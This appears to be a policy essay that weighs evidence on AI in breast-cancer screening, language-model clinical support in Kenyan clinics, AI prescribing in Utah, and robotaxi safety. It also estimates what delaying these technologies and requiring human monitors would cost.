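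It also recalled more women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to pass the trial's non-inferiority test. That means about one more cancer found and seven more women called back for every 1,000 screened. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the extra cancers were clinically important. The standard reading ran alongside, so no woman depended on the software alone. The trial is therefore good evidence about accuracy but weaker evidence about what would happen without radiologists.

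Eisemann and colleagues modelled a similar change, in which nobody read the 57% of scans that the software tagged as normal. The detection gain would have slipped only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Radiologists in the AI group had found 20 cancers among about 155,000 such scans, or one in 7,700, compared with one in 4,300 in the control group. That difference may be chance, but radiologists may also read a scan less carefully once the software has tagged it as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans and 30 seconds on the ones the software left unclassified. If they look at the tagged scans mainly to confirm the tag, removing that step would do less harm than it seems.

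Software that must also decide whom to recall does worse. Across nine studies that Ciurescu and colleagues pooled, AI alone caught 73% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. That means about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in MASAI. Part of the gap arises because radiologists meet to discuss suspicious scans and dismiss most of them. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses a model in which AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for two human readers, but produced so many false positives that AI-assisted reading was more cost-effective. The accuracy of AI alone also varied so much between studies that Ciurescu and colleagues want each programme to test the software on its own patients first.

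Newer software may not close the gap by itself. *Performance across different versions* compared an old and a new version of one AI model on past scans. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%, so the update mostly improved detection of cancers that radiologists could already find.

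### Language models in Kenyan clinics

A biopsy eventually settles whether a woman recalled from screening had cancer. General medicine seldom has so clear a test, so it is harder to tell whether a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) improves it. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at points such as diagnosis and prescription, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red alert before they continue, but they still make the decision.

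*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study. The tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

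A randomised trial in the same network then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures differ in direction, which shows how little can be concluded from 196 failures. The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The notes improved again, as experts were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate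 when the officer had the tool.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time and ignored it 23% of the time, and the panel thought their choice was justified in just 28% of cases. If the panel is right, giving officers the final say reduced the software's benefit. That supports giving the software more authority, but the trial didn't test doing so. The panel also rated 4.2% of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, and the officers were able to refuse that advice.

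The Kenyan results probably underestimate what language models can now do. Penda chose GPT-4o because it answered quickly, and more capable models have since replaced it. Penda's clinics were also better run than most, with regular audits, so there was less to improve. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an effect on hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial that far. They also warn that clinicians who rely on such a tool may lose some of their skill.

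### Prescriptions in Utah

No state seems to have gone further than Utah towards letting AI decide alone. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot called Doctronic (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription and sends it to a pharmacy, or passes the patient to a doctor if it finds a problem. State and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah used a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets officials waive laws for companies with promising technology.

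As of July, human doctors still had to review every renewal, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Utah began allowing AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case there too, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the renewals, because automatic renewal can miss side effects and drug interactions. They had learned of the programme from the news. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board, said the state had in effect told them they had no say. The programme's own oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as strict as those for doctors. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, thinks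 handing routine tasks to AI would let each doctor look after thousands more patients.

These positions are close in principle, since Bressman would accept a machine that had passed a proper test. The review phase could provide that test. A doctor checks the chatbot's decision on every renewal, so Utah could publish how often doctors overruled it and why. Utah would also need to know how often doctors make mistakes when they renew prescriptions without AI, because the number of overruled decisions would be hard to interpret without that human benchmark.

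### What slows adoption

Sweden moved quickly once it had evidence, and many of its regions have begun to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, calls this "a rather low bar to get started", since it mainly means adding software to existing computer systems. Elsewhere the rules and practicalities are harder. European guidelines recommend two readers, and Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, also interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of medical decisions made by AI. On their reading, European programmes can currently replace only one of the two radiologists, and could not adopt a strategy like the Spanish one unless the rules, or regulators' interpretation of them, changed.

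Hovda and colleagues also give a reason for hospitals not to hurry. Reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5%, or about 3.3 full-time jobs across the country. Extra recalls could easily use up that time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would take more time than the AI saved. Hospitals also have to pay for licences, IT work and local testing, and the testing needs the same radiologists they are short of. Hospitals may be buying slowly because the saving is small. The case for speed then depends on the extra cancers AI detects, and therefore on how many of them are overdiagnosed.

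In the United States, states oversee the people who practise medicine and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees devices, so it isn't always clear who should regulate medical AI. Doctronic's executives treat their chatbot as medical practice, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the company needed it. State legislatures have begun to write their own rules, and *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) lists examples from states including California and Rhode Island.

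California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on four such bills in September 2026. The physician Azra Bihorac reviews them in *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on her blog, Nonalgorithmic. Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. This rule would seem to prohibit a fully automated version of Utah's renewals, however accurate. He also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of medical AI to look for biased effects and reduce them.

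Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought the restrictions too broad, since a professional would have had to approve even routine screening decisions. Illinois had gone further in 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids AI to conduct therapy. Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode a computer's advice, objecting that it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards. California has therefore kept clinicians in charge without giving new protection to those who disagree with their hospital's software. Bihorac considers this the main gap. It affects safety as well as fairness, because clinicians who are afraid to overrule the software are less able to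 guard against its mistakes.

The strongest push in the other direction comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its model bill for state legislatures would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human involved in each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one if its AI did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of these services. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

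The bill's test for a full licence is the right one, since it compares the machine with a person doing the same work. But the evidence would come from patients during the two provisional years, after a licence that might be based only on the company's claims. The 90-day rule addresses a real problem, because regulators seldom face consequences for being slow, but it puts patients at risk when the office is overworked. The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed in October 2026 that AI should earn authority for particular clinical tasks through evidence and keep it through measured performance. This approach is safer, but it sets no deadline, and without one a demand for evidence can turn into a refusal.

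Each side also has money at stake. The Cicero Institute says that oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", and doctors do lose work if machines are allowed to prescribe. Bihorac replies that the bill serves AI companies too, for instance by capping some of the damages patients could win from companies in a sandbox. These motives don't show whether the AI is good enough, so a legislator should ask for an independent comparison of the AI and doctors on patients like those who would use the service.

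### Evidence of harm from waiting

The trials and programme evaluations described here compared two ways of working over the same period, and none measured harm from slow adoption. A direct study would count advanced cancers and deaths in regions that adopted AI early and in similar regions that adopted it late. Such a comparison may soon be possible in Sweden, because its regions are starting to use AI at different times.

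Waiting within a hospital is easier to observe. Women with an abnormal mammogram often wait weeks for a diagnosis. Marks reports that researchers at two University of California campuses used AI to identify those most likely to have cancer, so that they could start the diagnostic process immediately and sometimes have a biopsy the same day. This shows that AI can remove a delay, but a shorter wait improves health only if the earlier diagnosis changes the treatment or its result. Either way, it spares women weeks of worry.

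An estimate of the harm done when a hospital or health ministry is slow to adopt AI has to start from results like MASAI's. Those results imply that a programme screening a million women would find about 1,400 more cancers if it used AI. They do not show whether interval cancers would fall or how many of the extra cancers would ever have done harm, and the trial did not report whether fewer women died.

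## Counting what a delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on how much of the task people do, how much better the machine does it, and how long the delay lasts. The first two determine what a year of full use is worth:

harm avoided per year = exposure × (human error rate − machine error rate)

Exposure is how much of the task is done each year, such as miles driven or women screened. Driving is a simpler example than screening because avoiding a crash is clearly good, while some of the extra cancers that AI finds would never have caused harm.

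### Why a delay costs full years

New machines spread gradually. Suppose a city's robotaxi fleet would reach 10% of its final size in the first year, 30% in the second, 60% in the third and 100% from the fourth year on. If the city delays the launch by a year, each stage comes a year later. Over those four years, the city has 0, 10, 30 and 60% of the fleet instead of 10, 30, 60 and 100%. The shortfalls are 10, 20, 30 and 40%, which add up to 100%, or one year of the complete fleet's benefit.

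The same holds for any curve that levels off. Let B be the yearly benefit at full adoption and a(t) the share of full adoption in year t. A delay of D years turns a(t) into a(t − D), so the loss in year t is B × [a(t) − a(t − D)]. Summed until both curves level off, these losses equal B × D. A council that considers only the first year's few cars will therefore underestimate the loss, because the city stays a year behind until the fleet stops growing.

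The rule is only approximate. A late city may catch up, since by then the company has more cars to send and fewer bugs to fix, which would reduce the loss from the delay. The gap in error rates can shrink if human drivers get safer cars, or grow if the software improves. A ban with no end date has no D, so the loss grows by B every year.

### A fleet of 800 cars

A fleet of 800 cars, a number taken from a Washington bill, would drive 55.2 million miles a year if each car drove 69,000. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.20 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so the fleet would avoid about 11 such crashes a year. Delaying it by two years would result in about 22 more.

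Waymo's mileage per car can be checked by dividing its total driving by its fleet size. FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, a forecast of Waymo's growth, puts its driving at 6 million driverless miles a week in late November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had just recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. That works out at about 69,500 miles per car a year. But in June the fleet was 3,871 cars, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026), and Waymo gave its driving as a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 54,000 miles per car a year.

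California's figures fall in between. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there from July to September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Together, these figures imply at most about 63,000 miles per car a year. So 69,000 is at the high end, and the true annual average is probably lower.

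The choice of city matters more than the mileage. The gap is 0.09 in Phoenix and 0.37 in San Francisco, so the same 800 cars would avoid 5 crashes a year in Phoenix and 20 in San Francisco.

| Assumptions for 800 cars | Serious-injury crashes avoided per year |
|---|---|
| 69,000 miles per car, average gap | 11 |
| Same, Phoenix's rates | 5 |
| Same, San Francisco's rates | 20 |
| 54,000 miles per car, average gap | 9 |
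| 69,000 miles, but only miles with a rider replace human driving | 5.5 |
| Same, and a quarter of riders would not have gone by car | 4 |

The last two rows correct a flaw in the simple formula, which treats every robotaxi mile as a mile that a person would otherwise have driven. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. A passenger who would have driven their own car would not have driven those empty miles. A better version is:

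harm avoided = (human miles replaced × human rate) − (robotaxi miles × robotaxi rate)

If only the miles with a rider replace human driving, 800 cars replace 28.8 million human miles, and the benefit falls by half. This understates the benefit where the robotaxi replaces an Uber, because Uber drivers also drive without passengers between fares.

Robotaxi trips that replace bus or train rides shrink the figure further, since public transport injures few passengers per mile. So do trips that people make only because the robotaxi exists. These cause little harm themselves because the cars seldom crash, but the simple formula counts them as preventing human crashes that would never have happened. The table's figure of a quarter is an illustration, and the real share will differ between cities with and without a subway.

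Other omissions make the benefit look too small. A robotaxi that replaces a drunk driver's trip home removes far more risk per mile than one that replaces an average trip. The count also leaves out less serious injuries. By the simple formula, the same 800 cars would avoid about 160 crashes a year that cause such injuries.

An 800-car fleet is nearly the size of the one in Los Angeles. Herger lists just over 100 cars in Nashville and a few dozen in Denver, and Minneapolis would presumably have started at that scale. A hundred cars avoid one or two serious crashes a year, so the effect of the Minneapolis ordinance would have looked that small in its first year. If the fleet were going to grow to 800, though, a one-year delay would eventually result in closer to 11 additional serious crashes.

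According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), the company plans to grow from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027. A one-year delay across the whole company would leave it with roughly 15,500 fewer cars than planned at the end of 2027. At the average gap in serious-injury crash rates between Waymo and human drivers, and if every Waymo mile replaced a human-driven one, that shortfall would lead to extra serious-injury crashes at a rate of about 210 a year.

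This arithmetic would overstate the benefit if every car in the country drove itself. The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, and most crashes involve two. While robotaxis are rare, each one that avoids a crash prevents a whole crash. Once every car is automated, the formula counts the same prevented crash once for each car involved. At the national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the overstatement would be about 70%.

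### RAND's estimate for the whole country

The best-known attempt at a national figure dates from 2017, before driverless taxis had a crash record worth analysing. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, modelled how road deaths would vary with the date self-driving cars were introduced. Across 500 possible futures, they compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

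RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios in detail. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles 40 years after they are introduced. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years rather than 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

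The difference of 520,000 is close to what the delay rule gives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that death rate, if cars that are 90% safer drive 80% of the miles, they prevent roughly 27,000 deaths a year, or about 530,000 over 20 years. The match is partly luck, because Kalra and Groves also assumed that travel would grow, which raises the loss, and that uptake would be faster after the delay, which lowers it.

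The permissive policy saved more lives in the long term in every combination tested. In the short term, it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. These results are weaker evidence than their uniformity suggests, because in every future considered the cars are safer than people from the first day, so each early mile saves lives. Waiting could save more lives only if the late cars spread much faster or if waiting did not slow the cars' improvement, and the second possibility depends on how the cars learn.

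Kalra and Groves thought that self-driving cars improve mainly through driving, so a large public fleet would improve faster than a small test fleet. If so, waiting delays the improvement as well as the benefit. They found that releasing the cars early and waiting could lead to similar numbers of deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they considered this implausible.

After about 170 million miles, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes had already passed RAND's 75% threshold. That distance is a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The figure hasn't visibly improved with more miles since then, though Waymo has also expanded into places that are harder to drive in.

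Uptake has also been far lower than in RAND's first scenario. Self-driving cars arrived as taxis rather than as cars people can buy, and Waymo, at 6 million miles a week, drives about one in every ten thousand miles driven in the US.

This weakens the 2017 argument for letting mediocre cars onto the road so that they can learn. It does not strengthen the case against cars that are already much safer, because Kalra and Groves criticised refusing cars until they reached a standard that Waymo now seems to meet for injuries. Their question is still open for newcomers such as Tesla and Zoox, whose crash rates nobody outside the companies can calculate. The figure of half a million deaths depends on a 20-year national ban, so it would be wrong to cite it against a city ordinance. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017) calls the forces behind such projections "deeply uncertain".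 RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said he had no influence on the work.

### The risk of a backlash

Kalra warned that public anger after even a fairly safe self-driving car crashed could stop the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right threshold for allowing the cars on the road was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

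Cruise launched a commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2022 and pulled its cars off the streets after its handling of an October 2023 crash in which one of them dragged a pedestrian. By May 2024 it was driving again in some markets, but only with safety drivers, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors stopped funding the business that December. The rest of the industry carried on, and Waymo's paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to FutureSearch.

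The backlash ended Cruise but did not stop the other companies. The case is a poor test of Kalra's fear, though, because she had a relatively safe car in mind. Cruise had a bad crash record and had not fully reported the crash, so regulators had good reasons to treat it differently from Waymo.

Waymo's suspension from freeways is a better test. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The restriction lasts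 until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week, continued.

That was a narrow response, and an earlier freeway pause suggests that such responses do little harm. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and began to bring them back in late July. Hubbard calculates that its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and thinks the pause may explain the drop. That is about 250,000 fewer rides over the two months, or a million passenger miles. Even at San Francisco's benchmark rate, human drivers would have averaged less than one serious crash over that distance.

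Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand, and that companies would earn more trust by admitting the limits of their cars. If Reimer is right about the public, a short delay could reduce the risk of a long one. Six months of extra testing reduces the expected delay if it lowers the chance of a ten-year halt by more than five percentage points, because six months is 5% of ten years. Nobody knows the chance of such a halt, but experience since 2023 suggests that it is small as long as regulators act against the company at fault rather than against all companies.

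### Named and unnamed victims

Economists have debated this kind of loss longest in the case of medicines. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after the company applied, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly restarted the 60-day period for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, by asking for more data. Doctors then found that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective.

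After that law passed, the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found little sign that the drugs the law kept out would have been worse than those sold before. He estimated that the net loss to patients was like a tax of 5 to 10% on everything they spent on medicine. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that research had also become less productive in Britain, though by less than in the United States, which suggests the law explains only part of the fall.

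The debate also produced an explanation for why officials lean towards delay. When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, their families testify, and somebody loses a job. When a regulator holds back a drug that would have saved lives, patients die of the disease they already had, and usually nobody connects their deaths with the regulator. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too much, even when both errors kill the same number of people.

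AIDS was a notable exception because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand them, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route to approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. Robotaxis have almost no comparable group of supporters, because the people whom human drivers will injure in 2028 don't know it yet. The closest equivalent in Minneapolis was Justin Salisbury, the blind resident who could at least describe the rides that drivers had cancelled.

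Later evidence suggests that faster approval can be worth its risks, within limits. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. Extra reviewers help, but a deadline that forces a decision can do harm, which is a reason to be wary of the Cicero Institute's 90-day rule for medical AI.

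The delay formula assumes that the gap in error rates is known, but Kelsey didn't know it when she held up thalidomide's approval. Waiting was valuable because other countries were producing the evidence. Cities can learn about robotaxis in the same way, and Minneapolis could learn a good deal from a winter of service in Denver before its own robotaxis carried passengers. The argument for waiting gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and it fails if every city waits for the others.

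### Putting a price on a life

To compare injuries with wages or fares, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the value is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. Economists estimate such figures mostly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

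The department values injuries as fractions of a death, about 10% for a serious one and 0.3% for a minor one. Around a tenth of serious crashes involving human drivers are fatal, judging by the IIHS figures for American cities. If the 11 crashes avoided by 800 cars would have caused one death and ten serious injuries, avoiding them is worth about $28 million a year. Avoiding the 160 lesser crashes adds about $7 million if the injuries are minor. The total is $35 million, or about $43,000 per car. With the table's lowest estimate, the total is closer to $12 million, or $15,000 per car. These are the amounts to compare with a human-presence rule's other costs and savings.

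The method has weaknesses. Workers often don't know how dangerous their jobs are, and poor people accept risks for less money because they need it more, so agencies apply one average figure to everybody. Some economists would count years of life instead, as Philipson and colleagues did, which gives less weight to older people. The average figure also covers only the risk of death and injury, not what drivers lose with their jobs or the influence people have while a city still needs them to drive.

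## Counting the cost of services kept human

By the estimates above, each robotaxi avoids injuries worth between $15,000 and $43,000 a year. A paid monitor in its front seat would cost more, but the monitor receives the wage, so part of the expense only moves money from one person to another. In public arguments about such rules, opponents usually count the whole wage as waste, and supporters count all of it as a gain.

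### What a monitor adds to each ride

The added cost of a ride is the monitor's hourly wage divided by the number of rides per hour. Minneapolis' minimum wage is $16.37 an hour in 2026, according to the city's *Minneapolis minimum wage increases to $16.37 for all employers* (2025). It rises to $17.02 in January 2027, nine months before the ordinance would have started, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota and Minneapolis minimum wages going up*.

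The best local figure for rides per hour comes from Uber and Lyft trips. Parrott and Reich (2024), in *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options*, analysed more than 18 million Minnesota trips from 2022 for the state's labour department. An average trip in the Twin Cities took 25 minutes of the driver's working time, including the wait for a request and the drive to the pickup. At about 2.4 trips an hour, a monitor paid $16.37 an hour would add $6.90 to the cost of each trip, and the employer's payroll taxes would add about 50 cents more.

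Robotaxis may be less busy than that. Waymo's cars averaged about 18 trips a day each in early November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. The totals in Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) imply an average trip of 16 minutes, so each car has a passenger for only about five hours a day. The cost per ride therefore depends on how long the car stays out with a paid monitor.

| Hours per day with a monitor | Trips per hour | Wage per trip | Wage per car per year |
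|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.4 | $6.90 | $45,000 |
| 12 | 1.5 | $11.00 | $72,000 |
| 16 | 1.1 | $14.70 | $96,000 |

The first row assumes the car is as busy as an average Uber. A company that paid monitors by the hour would try to get close to that level by parking its cars at quiet times.

Parrott and Reich found that Twin Cities drivers kept $14.48 an hour after the costs of their cars, or about $6.10 a trip. Adjusted for inflation since 2022, the per-trip figure is roughly equal to the monitor's $6.90. A monitored robotaxi would therefore have about the same labour cost as an Uber, with sensors and remote support staff as extra costs. This supports Mayor Frey's prediction that the rule would act as a ban.

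### Which part of the wage is a loss

Money that moves from one group to another is a transfer. Deadweight loss is value that nobody receives because a rule wasted effort or stopped a worthwhile exchange.

Suppose a driverless ride costs $20 to provide and sells for $20. A rule then requires a monitor at $7 a ride, the company raises the fare to $27, and 20 of every 100 riders stop riding. The other 80 pay an extra $560, which all goes to the monitors. If the monitors could otherwise have done useful work for $12 an hour, slightly above Minnesota's minimum wage of $11.41, they give up about $5 of that work per ride. Society loses $400 of other work, and the monitors are only $160 better off. If they would have been unemployed and valued their free time at about $2.40 an hour, they give up free time worth $80 and are $480 better off.

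The 20 riders who gave up would have paid between $20 and $27, so they lose about $3.50 each on average, or $70 in total, which nobody receives.

| Per 100 original riders | Monitors have other work at $12 an hour | Monitors have no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to monitors | $160 | $480 |
| Wasted effort | $400 | $80 |
| Lost trips | $70 | $70 |
| Total cost to riders | $630 | $630 |

The deadweight loss is about three-quarters of the cost in one case and a quarter in the other. Evidence on how long displaced drivers stay out of work would help show which case is more realistic. The example also assumes that the monitor adds nothing to safety. If the monitor prevented crashes, the loss would be smaller.

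A fee can move the money with much less waste than the monitors do. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that a city council committee discussed per-mile fees and driver retraining fees for robotaxi companies in July, and that one councillor, Mitch Green, wants them to be hefty. In the example, a fee of $2 a ride would put off about six riders and raise $188, which is more than the $160 that monitors would gain if they had other work to go to. The loss from those forgone trips would be about $6. A fee of nearly $6 a ride would match the $480 that monitors would gain if they had no other work, and it would still waste less than the monitors do. But a fee only helps drivers if the city spends it on them, and it gives them money rather than a job.

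Riders pay in this example because the company can raise its fare. In Minneapolis, competition from Uber and Lyft would have made that difficult, so the company would have had to absorb the cost or stay away. Riders would then have paid no more than they do now, but they would have lost any future fare cuts. Those cuts are not guaranteed. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found in 2025 that Waymo's rides in San Francisco cost about a third more than Uber's. Fares will probably fall if fleets grow and rivals arrive, but a monitor's wage would limit how far they could fall.

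### Why the cost grows

Services that need a fixed amount of human time tend to become more expensive. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in their 1966 study of theatres and orchestras. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven string quartet as they did in his day, while a factory worker now produces many times more per hour. Factories can therefore pay more, and orchestras must raise pay too or lose their players. Since the musicians play no more music per hour, concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and haircuts.

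The labour cost of one ride is the hourly wage divided by the number of rides per hour. A monitor can sit in only one car, so the number of rides per hour can't rise much above 2.4. If wages grow 2% a year faster than prices, the labour cost doubles in 35 years, from $6.90 to about $13.80 in today's money. Minneapolis adjusts its minimum wage only for inflation, but a company would have to pay more than the minimum if other employers did.

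Baumol argued that a society can still afford services such as concerts as they become more expensive, because their prices rise as other work becomes more productive. It can buy as many concerts as before and more goods too. The people who suffer are those whose own incomes lag behind. A rule requiring a human to be present imposes the same rising costs on a service that could have avoided them.

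Cost disease also depends on wages rising elsewhere. If AI displaced so many people that wages stagnated, a rule requiring human monitors would cost less, and it would waste less of their labor because they would have fewer other jobs to go to.

### What existing rules have cost

Rules for older services give a better idea of the size of these effects. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951. In 2018 the state allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) compared daily prices there with those in the rest of Oregon from 2016 to 2019. The change cut prices by 4.4 cents a gallon, saving a household with three drivers about $90 a year. The saving on a 12-gallon fill is about 50 cents, far less than the $6.90 for a monitored ride, because one attendant can serve several cars at once.

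AAA, the American motorists' association, doesn't think the ban was a significant factor in prices, because the whole western region has long had the highest prices in the country and only Oregon banned self-service (East Oregonian, *AAA*, 2023). Melo's method is better suited to finding an effect as small as 4.4 cents, which is about 1% of a $4 gallon and would be hard to see in a comparison between states.

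Oregon legalised self-service petrol statewide in August 2023 but kept the attendants. Self-service pumps can't outnumber attended ones, according to Fortune (2023). OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023) reports that stations in the most populous counties must still offer full service at the same price. Drivers who fill their own tanks there still help pay for the attendants. A union representing workers at grocery store fuel stations called the law a "blatant cash grab" that would save companies millions of dollars in wages and benefits. Those savings would equal the attendants' loss only if they found no other work.

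Occupational licences exclude other people rather than machines, but they also make customers pay for a worker who meets the rule. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983, while other states continued. Brandon Pizzola and Alexander Tabarrok, in research summarised by the Cato Institute, compared funeral workers' pay in Colorado with pay in other states, then with pay in other industries. Both comparisons showed that pay fell by about 11% over about seven years. A third comparison, with a "doppelganger" Colorado made from a composite of other states, put the fall at 8 to 19%.

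Prices fell even more, by nearly 15%. Wages are only part of the cost of a funeral, so cheaper labour can't explain the whole drop. Cremation also became more common. Earlier research suggests that funeral directors who must be embalmers push families towards costlier burials, so a rule about who does the work can also keep a more expensive service in use.

Colorado will license funeral workers again from 2027, after gruesome abuses were discovered in 2023. Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *Colorado’s Funeral Mistake* (2026) that there is no evidence of more abuse in Colorado than elsewhere, and that training hours have little to do with such crimes. He is probably right about the training. But he points to similar cases in other states rather than comparing rates, so the quality of the service is still unclear.

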